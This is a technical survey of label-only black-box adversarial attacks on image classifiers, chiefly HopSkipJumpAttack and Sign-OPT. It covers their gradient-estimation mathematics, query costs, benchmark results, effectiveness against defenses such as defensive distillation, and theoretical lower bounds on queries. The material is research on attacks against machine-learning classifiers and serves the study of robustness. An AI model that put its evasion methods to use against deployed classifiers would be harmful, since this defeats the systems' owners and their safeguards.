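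If D is 3 on ImageNet, δ is 0.00002 and a typical probe changes each pixel value by only about 0.00000005. A service that rounds pixel values to 255 levels would therefore erase the probes.

Chen and colleagues tested probe sizes from 0.01 to 100 times their proposed size on a CIFAR-10 network. The proposed size gave estimates with the highest average cosine similarity to the true gradient.

### Subtracting the average label

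When 84% of the labels are +1 and 16% are −1, their mean is 0.68. The plain average of label times direction includes 0.68 times the average of the random directions, which is noise. Subtracting the mean, which Chen and colleagues call a baseline, from each label removes this noise. In this worst case, the variance of the estimate falls by almost half, from about 1/q to (1 − 0.68²)/q, or 0.54/q. The expected direction stays the same because the random directions have an expected value of zero.

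The baseline uses labels that the attack already has. Chen and colleagues prove that it reduces the variance whenever the expected label is more than roughly 1/√q from zero. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it helped most when δ was badly chosen and the labels were very uneven. If every probe returns the same label, the plain average would send the attack in a random direction, while the baseline makes the estimate zero.

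Sign-OPT's formula has no baseline. If the search overshoots g(θ) by more than g typically changes when θ turns, most signs come out as −1 and the sum is mostly noise. Sign-OPT therefore depends on measuring g precisely before each estimate.

### Both attacks turn the ray the same way

Ma and colleagues sort label-only attacks into those that move along the boundary, such as HopSkipJumpAttack, and those that search over rays, such as Sign-OPT. The gradient of g shows that both kinds estimate almost the same quantity.

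For a θ of length 1, a small sideways turn u changes g by about −g(θ) (n·u) / (n·θ), as the slope formula for OPT showed. Stretching θ doesn't change g at all. Together these give the whole gradient:

∇g(θ) = −g(θ) (n − (n·θ)θ) / (n·θ)

The vector n − (n·θ)θ is the part of n perpendicular to the ray. Ma and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to prove that g has a gradient wherever the margin is smooth and its slope along the ray isn't zero. The second condition excludes rays that are tangent to the boundary where they meet it.

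Sign-OPT therefore estimates the negative of the sideways part of n and moves θ against that estimate, which turns the ray towards the sideways part of n. HopSkipJumpAttack estimates the whole of n and moves the image along it. The part of this move along the ray changes only how far out the image is, which the next binary search undoes. The sideways part of the move also turns the ray towards the sideways part of n.

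Sign-OPT's probes all lie at distance g(θ) from x0, so they test only sideways changes, while HopSkipJumpAttack probes in every direction, including towards and away from x0. This difference hardly matters when the ray is far from perpendicular to the boundary. As the attack converges, though, the sideways part of the boundary normal n shrinks. Its length is 0.87 when the angle between the ray and n is 60 degrees, 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.017 at 1 degree. The noise in HopSkipJumpAttack's estimate does not shrink with it, so less and less of each move turns the ray in a useful direction. Sign-OPT's estimate should remain useful later into an attack, until errors in g or the curvature of the boundary make it unreliable.

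*Sign-OPT* found this pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended closer to the original image. *Sign-OPT* offers a different explanation, that its estimate varies less because it compares two points, while HopSkipJumpAttack uses one. This distinction is weaker than it sounds, because both attacks use one new label per direction and compare it with a boundary point they have already located.

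### Where the queries go

For an ImageNet image in l2 distance, HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search has to shrink the bracket by a factor of d^(3/2), or about 58 million. This takes 26 halvings and therefore 26 labels. The estimate at iteration t takes another 100√t. Adding these up gives the number of complete iterations that each budget allows, leaving aside the few queries for choosing step lengths:

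| Query budget | Iterations | Labels in the last estimate | Share spent on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 224 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 16 | 400 | 91% |
| 20,000 | 42 | 648 | 94% |
| 25,000 | 49 | 700 | 95% |

With 25,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack can turn the ray only about 50 times. If its binary searches needed no queries, it would save about 5% of the total, so a large saving has to come from estimating n with fewer labels or making fewer estimates. OPT, in contrast, uses nearly all of its labels for binary searches.

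Doubling d adds only one or two labels to each binary search. The l-infinity version needs a finer bracket, d^(−2) instead of d^(−3/2), which takes 35 labels on ImageNet.

### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with the Boundary Attack and OPT on a ResNet-50 network, using 100 ImageNet images. The table gives median l2 distances:

| Goal | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | Boundary Attack | OPT |
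|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 9.75 | 36.86 | 33.60 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 2.30 | 31.95 | 13.91 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 0.84 | 2.71 | 5.26 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 71.99 | 87.49 | 84.38 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 38.79 | 82.91 | 71.83 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 10.95 | 40.92 | 53.78 |

In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than either of the other attacks did with 20,000. A distance of 0.84, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about half a brightness level, out of 255.

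In targeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack's images were still further from the originals after 20,000 queries than they were in untargeted attacks after 1,000. Chen and colleagues say this is because the targeted problem is inherently harder and because starting from an arbitrary image of the target class can trap the attack in a bad local minimum. On ImageNet, the attack had not converged after 25,000 queries.

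For l-infinity distance, the attack uses only the signs of the estimated gradient and moves every value by the same amount. Its median untargeted distance on ImageNet was 0.007 after 20,000 queries, compared with 0.030 for the Boundary Attack and 0.248 for OPT. Both were weak baselines here, because Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for l2 distance only, and OPT barely improved between 1,000 and 20,000 queries.

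Chen and colleagues also compare their results with white-box attacks. They report that untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack matched C&W on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the C&W distance, 0.96, is for targeted attacks, which are harder. Targeted HopSkipJumpAttack was at a distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, more than ten times as far away. The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because both attacks are targeted. C&W averaged a distance of 0.33, and HopSkipJumpAttack reached a similar distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

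The distances can't be compared with those in *Sign-OPT*, even though both experiments used ResNet-50 networks and ImageNet images. OPT reached a distance of 5.26 after 20,000 queries in one experiment and 16.77 after 30,000 in the other, so the choice of images, starting points or settings must have made a large difference.

### The two attacks side by side

In 2025, Xu and colleagues ran both attacks under the same conditions on 1,000 ImageNet images and two target models, the convolutional network Inception-v4 and the vision transformer Swin. The table gives mean l2 distances for some of their query budgets. They ran untargeted attacks only up to 10,000 queries.

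| Model and goal | Attack | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 | |
| | Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 23.27 | 8.79 | |
| Swin, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 45.86 | 27.32 | 10.64 | |
| | Sign-OPT | 53.40 | 26.41 | 9.90 | |
| Inception-v4, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 79.00 | 60.90 | 32.95 | 19.52 |
| | Sign-OPT | 65.20 | 48.33 | 27.53 | 16.28 |
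| Swin, targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 50.96 | 39.26 | 21.73 | 12.75 |
| | Sign-OPT | 44.91 | 35.98 | 25.27 | 19.95 |

The untargeted results are consistent with the geometry. On both models, HopSkipJumpAttack was ahead at 2,000 queries and Sign-OPT was ahead from 4,000 onward. Ma and colleagues also found that Sign-OPT overtook HopSkipJumpAttack on another vision transformer, between 2,000 and 5,000 queries.

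In the targeted attacks on Swin, by contrast, Sign-OPT led early and then fell well behind, so something other than the accuracy of its labels must have held it back. Another result in the same experiment suggests that the problem was how it used them. Xu and colleagues' own attack, ARS-OPT, is built on the same signed directions, but it adds momentum, a running total of past estimates, and estimates each gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. It reached 6.96 on Swin after 20,000 queries, against Sign-OPT's 19.95. Xu and colleagues think the lookahead makes the search less likely to end in a local minimum. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, though, ARS-OPT was slightly behind Sign-OPT at every budget from 4,000 to 10,000 queries.

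### Models without a usable gradient

The theory assumes a smooth margin, but the method needs only a boundary with a normal. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. They set each pixel to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was above a threshold, before passing the image to the forest. This model has no usable gradient, but its boundary has flat faces where the label changes when one pixel crosses the threshold. Labels can reveal which pixel that is.

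With the threshold at 0.5, HopSkipJumpAttack reached a median l2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. With the threshold at 0.1, where small changes can switch on dark pixels, about 96% of HopSkipJumpAttack's examples were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries.

Defensive distillation, which makes gradients vanish without moving the boundary, did not stop the attack either. On MNIST, the attack succeeded within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, changes the boundary and was a much stronger defense. With 50,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 11.0% of images, slightly more than the 7.4% for BIM, a white-box attack.

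Region-based classification, another defence, caused more trouble because it takes a majority vote over randomly shifted copies of the input, so the same input near the boundary can get different labels on different queries. One misleading label in a binary search makes the attack discard the half of the bracket that contains the boundary, and every later step then searches in the wrong place. This made the attack unstable, so Chen and colleagues stopped the search once the bracket had shrunk to 1% of the line's length, instead of the usual 0.005% for MNIST. With 2,000 queries, the attack then succeeded within an l-infinity distance of 0.3 on 82% of images and within an l2 distance of 3 on 93%.

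## How accuracy depends on queries and dimension

HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT both multiply random directions by signs and add them up, at a cost of one label per sign. If every sign is right, the accuracy of the sum depends on only two numbers: the labels q and the dimension d. Ma and colleagues worked out the exact relation in 2025. Take q random directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and let c be the cosine between the estimate and the true direction. Then

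average of c² = (1/d) (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

For an ImageNet image and 100 labels, this is 0.000425, so c is typically about 0.02. The estimate is then about 88.8 degrees from the true gradient, or almost perpendicular to it.

### Where the formula comes from

The accuracy depends only on the angles between the boundary normal n and the random directions, so we can fix the directions and make n random instead. We use the first q coordinate axes as the directions, and n is a random vector of length 1 with coordinates n₁ to n_d. A probe along axis i then gives the sign of n_i.

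The signed sum has +1 or −1 in each of its first q coordinates and 0 in the others, so its length is √q. Each sign matches its own coordinate of n, so the dot product with n is a sum of absolute values:

c = (|n₁| + … + |n_q|) / √q

Squaring this gives q terms of the form n_i² and q(q − 1) terms of the form |n_i||n_j|, all divided by q. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The product of two different absolute values averages 2/(πd). The total is therefore 1/d + (q − 1) × 2/(πd), which is the formula. The same argument works for Sign-OPT, with the gradient direction of g in place of n.

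We can check this on the toy classifier, where n has coordinates 0.812 and 0.584 at the end of the 60-degree ray. Probing to the right and upwards therefore gives c = (0.812 + 0.584)/√2 = 0.99, which matches the cosine of the 9-degree error found earlier.

The factor 1/d reduces accuracy the most. Because n has length 1, its coordinates are smaller when there are more of them. On ImageNet, a typical coordinate is 0.0026, and only about one random direction in 10,000 has a cosine with n above 0.01 in absolute value. The best of 200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.008. The signed sum of all 200 reaches 0.029, because the parts along n all point the same way and their sum grows in proportion to q, while the sum of the parts perpendicular to n grows only in proportion to √q.

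The absolute values also mean that c can't be negative, so even a very poor estimate points to the correct side of the boundary as long as the signs are right. With 100 labels on ImageNet, nearly all estimates have a cosine between 0.017 and 0.024, so an attacker is unlikely to get a much better one by chance.

### How many labels an accurate estimate takes

The first table gives the typical cosine (the square root of the average c²) for several values of q:

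| Labels q | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 400 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.041 |
| 3,072 | | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The second gives the labels needed for a chosen cosine:

| Cosine c | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 48 | 2,400 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 190 | 9,500 |
| 0.5 | 310 | 1,200 | 59,000 |

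Doubling the cosine takes about four times as many labels, since c² grows in proportion to q. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) proved the same square-root growth with upper and lower bounds on the expected cosine. They concluded that few queries are enough for a moderate cosine but not for a high one. On ImageNet, however, even a moderate cosine takes many queries. By the end of a 25,000-query run, HopSkipJumpAttack uses 700 labels for each estimate, and the formula still gives a cosine of only 0.054.

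Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, had already calculated a cosine of around 0.02 for 100 labels on ImageNet. Their formula is a constant times √(q/d), but they show only that the constant lies between 2/π (about 0.64) and 1. The exact result of Ma and colleagues gives a constant of about 0.80 for any image of realistic size.

With a constant of 0.80, the cosine also stops rising at 0.80, when q = d, because a d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. At that point the attacker knows the sign of each coordinate of n but not the coordinate's magnitude.

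HopSkipJumpAttack draws its directions independently, so they are only nearly perpendicular, and the calculation changes slightly. Along n, the signed sum has a length of about q√(2/(πd)). Perpendicular to n, it is a sum of q random vectors, each of length almost 1, and has a length of about √q. The ratio of the two squared lengths is c²/(1 − c²), which gives

q ≈ (π/2) d c² / (1 − c²)

On ImageNet, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 79,000 labels with independent directions, compared with 59,000 with perpendicular ones, because independent directions partly overlap. For a cosine of 0.1 the difference is only 1%, so making the directions perpendicular gains almost nothing at the accuracies attacks reach. With independent directions the cosine can exceed 0.80, the limit for perpendicular ones, but reaching 0.9 would take about a million labels.

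### What the signs cost

Suppose the attacker could measure the exact slope along each of the q directions instead of its sign. In the coordinate picture, the attacker would then know n₁ to n_q. Ma and colleagues point out that the best estimate from these directions is the projection of the gradient onto the space they span, which keeps the first q coordinates and sets the others to zero. The squared cosine is then n₁² + … + n_q², which averages q/d.

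With signs, the squared cosine is about 2q/(πd), so having only signs multiplies the number of directions needed by π/2, or about 1.57. The same factor applies to independent directions. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), which deals with models that return scores, approximates the expected cosine from exact slopes as √(q/(d + q − 1)). By that formula, a cosine of 0.5 on ImageNet would take about 50,000 directions, and the 79,000 needed with signs is about 1.57 times as many.

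Dimension matters far more: going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies d by 49, and the number of labels needed for a given cosine with the true gradient grows by the same factor. Even an attacker who could measure the exact slope along a direction with one query would need 38,000 perpendicular directions to reach a cosine of 0.5 on ImageNet.

This also explains why Sign-OPT needs fewer queries than OPT. If a binary search takes 10 labels, then 200 labels give 20 exact slopes and an average squared cosine of 20/d. Using the same 200 labels for signs gives about 127/d, more than six times as much. In general, when a distance takes k labels, signs give an average squared cosine about 2k/π times as large, so they are better when k is 2 or more. For the 14 labels per distance estimated earlier for OPT on ImageNet, the factor is about 9. In the Sign-OPT experiments, the number of queries fell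 five- to tenfold, which is about what this predicts if progress depends on the squared cosine.

### Wrong signs, loose bounds and measured cosines

All of this assumes that the signs are right. Curvature makes some of them wrong, but mostly for directions that contribute little to the cosine anyway. Li and colleagues (2020) prove that, for perpendicular directions, curvature leaves at least this fraction of the expected cosine:

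2 (1 − (Lδ / (2‖∇S‖))²)^((d−1)/2) − 1

The symbols are the same as in the bound from Chen and colleagues. On ImageNet, the fraction stays above 90% as long as Lδ/‖∇S‖ is below about 0.0017, while their bound guarantees a cosine of 0.9 only when the ratio is about 1/800 of that. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues bound the tilt that would remain after infinitely many labels, and a slight tilt has little effect while noise keeps the cosine at 0.02.

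*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that holds with high probability for a single estimate, rather than on average. It contains a sampling error of order d² ln(d/p)/q, where p is the chance that the bound fails. With p = 5% on ImageNet, the bound guarantees nothing until q reaches tens of billions, although the average cosine is already 0.5 at 59,000 labels. The extra factor of d arises because the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each coordinate separately, allowing for coordinates as large as 1 when a typical one is 0.0026. The bound shows that more labels help and more dimensions hurt, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels an attack needs.

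Li and colleagues (2021) compared estimated gradients with true ones by running HopSkipJumpAttack, and six attacks that draw their directions from a smaller set, on models whose gradients they could compute. For ImageNet, they plotted the measured cosines on a scale that runs to only about 0.03, which is consistent with the 0.02 that the formula gives for 100 labels in the full space. Across their four datasets, attacks with higher cosines also got closer to the original image, and faster, so the cosine is a useful measure of an attack's efficiency.

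d counts every number in the input, whether or not it carries information. In the same experiments, Li and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation to create a high-dimensional problem. This adds no detail, but it raises d from 3,072 to 150,528 and lowers the formula's cosine for 100 labels from 0.14 to 0.02. An attacker who knows about the enlargement can avoid most of this loss by sampling small images and enlarging those.

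Chen and colleagues measured cosines on ordinary CIFAR-10 images at every tenth iteration from 10 to 60. The formula predicts values rising from 0.25 to 0.37 over this range, because HopSkipJumpAttack uses more labels in later iterations. The formula has no term for probe size, so it can't predict the lower cosines they found with badly sized probes. It is best read as the cosine an attacker gets when everything else is well chosen.

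### Progress with a poor estimate

A cosine of 0.02 sounds useless, but the attacks work. A flat boundary shows why. Let r be the distance from x0 to its closest point, so that a ray in direction θ meets it at g(θ) = r/(n·θ). The attack turns the ray towards an estimate that has cosine c with the sideways part of n. Turning by an angle ψ changes n·θ to

(n·θ) cos ψ + c √(1 − (n·θ)²) sin ψ

With the best choice of ψ, the square of this is (n·θ)² + c²(1 − (n·θ)²). Since n·θ is r/g, the new distance satisfies

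1 − (r/g_new)² = (1 − c²) (1 − (r/g)²)

A perfect estimate has c = 1 and reaches the closest point in one turn. Any other estimate shrinks the remaining gap by the factor 1 − c². Here is what happens on ImageNet with 100 labels per estimate, starting 40 times too far away:

| Estimates | Labels used for them | Distance, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14 |
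| 100 | 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 1.07 |

The first estimate shortens the distance by almost a quarter, even though it is more than 88 degrees off. A ray that meets the boundary 40 times as far away as its nearest point runs almost parallel to it, so a slight turn in roughly the right direction brings the crossing point much closer. Later, the ray is steeper, so the same turn shortens the distance much less.

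From a distant start, getting within 10% of the shortest distance takes about 2.75d labels, or about 2,200 for MNIST, 8,400 for CIFAR-10 and 410,000 for ImageNet. These figures are rough because real boundaries are not flat and real attacks need extra labels to find the best angle. They are consistent with HopSkipJumpAttack converging much more slowly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the number of queries needed depends on the input dimension and the smoothness of the boundary.

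Assuming a flat boundary slightly underestimates how quickly the distance shrinks with more queries, at least on ImageNet. Under that assumption, the distance should halve between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, but HopSkipJumpAttack's median untargeted distance fell by a factor of 2.7.

Because c² is nearly proportional to q, one estimate from 400 labels shrinks the gap about as much as four estimates from 100 labels each. Progress depends mostly on the total number of labels, so an attacker can't avoid needing many labels by making each estimate more accurate. The main reason not to use very few labels per estimate is that each estimate also needs a binary search, which takes 26 labels for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet. With the search included, using 100 labels per estimate gives 2.7 times as much progress per query as using 10, but going from 100 to 400 adds only another 18%.

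In practice, the choice of q can matter more than this. Ma and colleagues tested different values in Prior-OPT, an attack that combines random directions with the gradient of a surrogate model. A smaller q did better early in the attack and worse later. One likely reason is that the surrogate's gradient provides much of the useful information at first, so querying labels along random directions mainly delays the next step.

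ARS-OPT uses momentum, which is another way to combine many poor estimates. Xu and colleagues measure the slope of g along the signed sum, then scale the sum to length 1 and multiply it by that slope. They prove that the result, on average, equals the gradient multiplied by the average of c², the factor in the formula. Their convergence proof needs an estimate that equals the gradient on average, so they divide by this factor, which for a 224 by 224 image and q = 200 means multiplying by about 1,200. The corrected vector is typically 34 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it is noise that only later estimates can cancel.

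## Lower limits on queries for any label-only method

A method that uses the labels it already has to choose each new probe, or combines labels in some way other than adding up signs along random directions, might need far fewer labels. For a flat boundary, a short calculation shows a limit on how many queries any such method can save.

### Counting the possible outputs

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a known distance r from x0, and its normal n is equally likely to point in any direction. The attacker sends q queries, chosen in any way, and then outputs a direction v whose cosine with n should be at least c.

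1. Each query has two possible answers. For any fixed method, the output depends only on the sequence of answers, so there are at most 2^q possible outputs.
2. Each output is good enough for only some normals. On the sphere of all unit vectors, these normals form a cap around v, which covers a share of at most about (1 − c²)^((d−1)/2).
3. Together, the caps cover at most 2^q times this share. A method that works for most normals needs caps that cover most of the sphere.

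So q must be at least about

((d − 1)/2) log₂(1/(1 − c²))

Random choices don't get around this, because the argument holds for every outcome of those choices. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) proves almost the same bound on the size of a cap, with d − 2 in place of d − 1. At c = 1/2, this changes q by less than one label.

In two dimensions the caps are arcs of a circle. Three labels allow eight outputs, so at best each output covers a 45-degree arc, and the attacker can be sure of n only to within 22.5 degrees. Each further label halves this error. In many dimensions a cap covers a far smaller share of the sphere, about 10^(−9,400) for an ImageNet image and c = 1/2.

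To find an adversarial point at twice the minimum distance r, an attacker needs a direction whose cosine with n is at least 1/2, because any point beyond the boundary is at least r away from x0 along n. By the formula, this takes about 31,000 labels for ImageNet and 640 for CIFAR-10. A single sum of signed perpendicular directions needs 59,000 and 1,200, so the best possible method could save at most about half of the labels.

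### A higher limit from exact slopes

The real limit at this accuracy is higher than 31,000 queries. As the previous section showed, an attacker who could measure exact slopes would still need about 38,000 perpendicular directions to reach a cosine of 1/2 on ImageNet. If the boundary is flat, this attacker could work out every label from the slopes and so run any label-only method. No label-only method can therefore need fewer queries than the best method that uses exact slopes.

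Choosing the directions adaptively doesn't help an attacker who measures exact values either. After q measurements, the unmeasured part of n is still equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining d − q dimensions. The average squared cosine is therefore about q/d at best, so q must be at least about c²d. This limit is higher than the counting limit only when c is below 0.71.

The table gives both limits for ImageNet. The last column is the number of labels an attack needs if it uses signed sums to turn the ray in many small steps. This number comes from the flat-boundary calculation in the previous section and doesn't count the labels used in binary searches.

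| Cosine c | Distance, as a multiple of r | Counting limit | Limit from exact slopes | Signed sums in small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4,400 | 6,000 | 9,700 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31,000 | 38,000 | 68,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 180,000 | 120,000 | 390,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 430,000 | 150,000 | 930,000 |

At every accuracy, the small steps take between 1.6 and 2.2 times as many labels as the higher of the two limits, which leaves little room for a better method. No method can reliably get closer than about 12 times the minimum distance with 1,000 labels, or about 2.5 times with 25,000.

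Both limits assume that only two classes occur. With a thousand possible classes, one label could in principle carry about ten bits, which would cut the counting limit to a tenth. HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT don't use this extra information.

The most important assumption is that the attacker knows nothing about n in advance. If n lies in a known space of k dimensions, k replaces d in both formulas. For example, if the attacker knew that the CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged to ImageNet size, the limit at c = 1/2 would fall from 38,000 labels to about 770.

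### Methods for very accurate estimates

A single signed sum is an inefficient way to get a very accurate normal, because halving a small error takes four times as many labels. According to the counting limit, halving it should take only about d more labels, one for each dimension.

Adaptive methods come close to this limit. For a flat boundary, the method in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) finds the normal to within an error ε using on the order of d log(1/ε) labels. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, treat curved boundaries, using answers about which of two points is better. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) answers, and their own needs d log(d/ε). Their method looks for d − 1 directions that are almost perpendicular to n, which leaves n as the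 only remaining direction.

These methods are of little use to an attacker with 25,000 queries for an ImageNet image. For an error of 0.1, d log₂(d/ε) is about 3 million, before any constant factor. With far fewer labels than dimensions, no method can find n accurately, and at low accuracy signed sums are already close to the limit.

### Limits for minimising a convex function

Most published limits concern a different problem, finding the lowest point of an unknown convex function. Such a function is bowl-shaped, so it has no local minima other than its lowest point. When a query returns only one bit, that bit usually shows which of two points has the lower value. Sign-OPT's labels provide much the same kind of comparison.

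One-bit answers are nearly as good as exact values here too. In *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, Richtárik and Mahran (2026) study smooth convex functions in d dimensions whose gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The search starts within a distance R of the minimum and must get within ε of the lowest value. With A = LR²/ε, their method needs about d√A comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For A between 32 and d², even a method with exact values needs on the order of d√A queries. Earlier comparison methods needed about dA or d² comparisons, so the new method improved the dependence on accuracy but kept the factor d.

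Without smoothness, the number of queries grows roughly as d². *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, July 2026) considers convex functions with slopes of at most 1 on a ball of radius 1. It proves that a deterministic method given exact function values needs at least on the order of d²/log d queries to get within ε₀/√d of the minimum, where ε₀ is a small constant. The best earlier lower limit was of order d, while a method from 1996 needed about d² log² d queries. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger published a version verified by the proof-checking program Lean.

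The extra factor of d comes from the number of unknowns in this proof's hard functions. Each function is the maximum of d/2 linear functions, each with d/2 unknown numbers, so there are about d²/4 numbers to find, compared with about d for a flat boundary at a known distance.

*Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (Basu, Kerger and Molinaro, 2025) proves a similar limit for one-bit answers. The task is to find a point in an unknown convex set. At any point outside the set, the searcher can choose a vector and ask whether it has a positive dot product with the normal of a plane that separates the point from the set. This is much like a label-only probe near a boundary, which gives the sign of n·u. The search takes on the order of d² such answers, because it needs about d different planes and each has d coordinates. *Information Complexity of Mixed-integer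 Convex Optimization* (2023) allowed any yes-or-no question about the planes and proved a weaker limit, of order d^(8/7).

Noise can greatly increase the number of queries needed. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies comparisons that are sometimes wrong, for convex functions that curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. If the answers become less reliable as the two values get closer, as they do when each value has random noise added to it, the error after T comparisons is at least of order √(d/T), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If every answer is right with the same probability above one half, the lower limit on the error shrinks exponentially with T/d. A classifier that always gives the same label for the same input is closer to this second case, so the √(d/T) limit doesn't apply to it.

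### When the boundary can have any convex shape

In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied adversarial examples directly, asking how many labels a spammer needs to find a message that passes a filter and is almost as close as possible to the original spam. They required the number of queries to grow no faster than a power of d. For linear classifiers, they met this requirement with about one binary search per dimension, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes.

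Nelson and colleagues extended this to classifiers for which one of the two regions is convex. If the original class has the convex region, the same distance measure makes the problem easy. The points within a given distance of x0 form a shape with 2d corners, and because the region is convex, if any of these points has the wrong label, so does at least one corner. The attacker only has to query the corners and adjust the distance by binary search. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least d queries in the worst case, or as many as one binary search takes if that is more.

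The l2 distance is very different. To guarantee a point within twice the minimum distance, any method needs at least

(4/3)^((d−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For an MNIST image this is about 10^49.

The proof uses a ball around x0 that may have a cap cut off. Everything inside the remaining shape has the original label. At the cut, the boundary is less than half as far from x0 as it is elsewhere, but nothing on the rest of the ball shows where the cut is. Each query can rule out only about one possible cap, so the attacker has to try them all. A flat boundary involves about the same number of possible caps, but each label can rule out half of the remaining ones, so the number of labels needed is only the logarithm of the number of caps.

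Estimating gradients doesn't help when the decision boundary is a sliced ball. On the round part, the ray distance g is the same in all nearby directions, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops, as it would at any other local minimum.

Nelson and colleagues give a randomised method for the case where the wrong class has the convex region instead. Its query count grows as about d⁵, which counts as efficient in theory, but for MNIST d⁵ is about 3 × 10^14.

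### Limits for trained classifiers

In practice, an attacker may know a lot about how the classifier was trained. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) therefore consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the learning algorithm, the data distribution and the correct labels, but not the training examples. After querying the classifier, the attacker must choose a small change for every possible input. The attack succeeds if these changes cause at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause.

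Głuch and Urbanke use another counting argument to derive their general limit. If no single set of changes works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about log₂(1/s) queries. The limit rises with the variety of possible boundaries, which they describe in terms of the boundary's entropy.

They apply this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Their data lie on two parallel lines in a plane, one for each class. With m training examples, the attacker needs on the order of m queries to come within a fixed fraction of the achievable error, because each part of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, and finding one part gives no information about the rest. A linear classifier trained on the same data would have a straight boundary, and they expect two binary searches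 to be enough to find it, however large m is.

Głuch and Urbanke also study quadratic networks, small neural networks that square weighted sums of their inputs, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The decision boundary of such a network is an ellipsoid. They argue for a lower limit of order d queries, but prove it only for a simplified classifier whose errors all lie in one randomly placed cap. Finding the cap is much like finding an unknown normal, so the flat-boundary calculation would also suggest a limit of order d. They conjecture that real quadratic networks are at least as hard to attack, and think that about d² queries should be enough, since an ellipsoid has about d² parameters.

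Many learning algorithms also have a proven lower limit on queries that grows with the classifier's accuracy, but only very slowly. If a classifier is wrong on one input in a billion and an ideal attacker could fool it on half of all inputs, this lower limit is at most about 27 queries.

Showing that a classifier is robust can be harder than attacking it. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask how many labels a user needs to estimate how often small changes could fool a classifier. For some simple kinds of classifier, no finite number of queries is enough.

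### Why the limits don't settle the cost for one image

No lower limit is possible for one particular network and one particular image, because some method outputs the closest adversarial example without any queries, even if nobody knows which method it is. Similarly, Głuch and Urbanke point out that, under their definition, an attacker who also knew the training examples could reconstruct the classifier without any queries if training involved no randomness. A lower limit therefore has to apply to a set of classifiers that the attacker can't tell apart in advance. The sets used in these proofs are quite unlike the networks that people attack.

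The results on convex functions don't apply to the ray distance g, which is not convex. Kerger's limit is also for extreme accuracy. The proof allows ε₀ = 10⁻⁷, so for d = 150,528 the method has to get within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the lowest value, while an attacker may be satisfied with twice the minimum distance. Nelson and colleagues' limit covers sliced balls, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Głuch and Urbanke's limits are for attacks on the whole distribution of inputs, so attacking a single image may take fewer queries.

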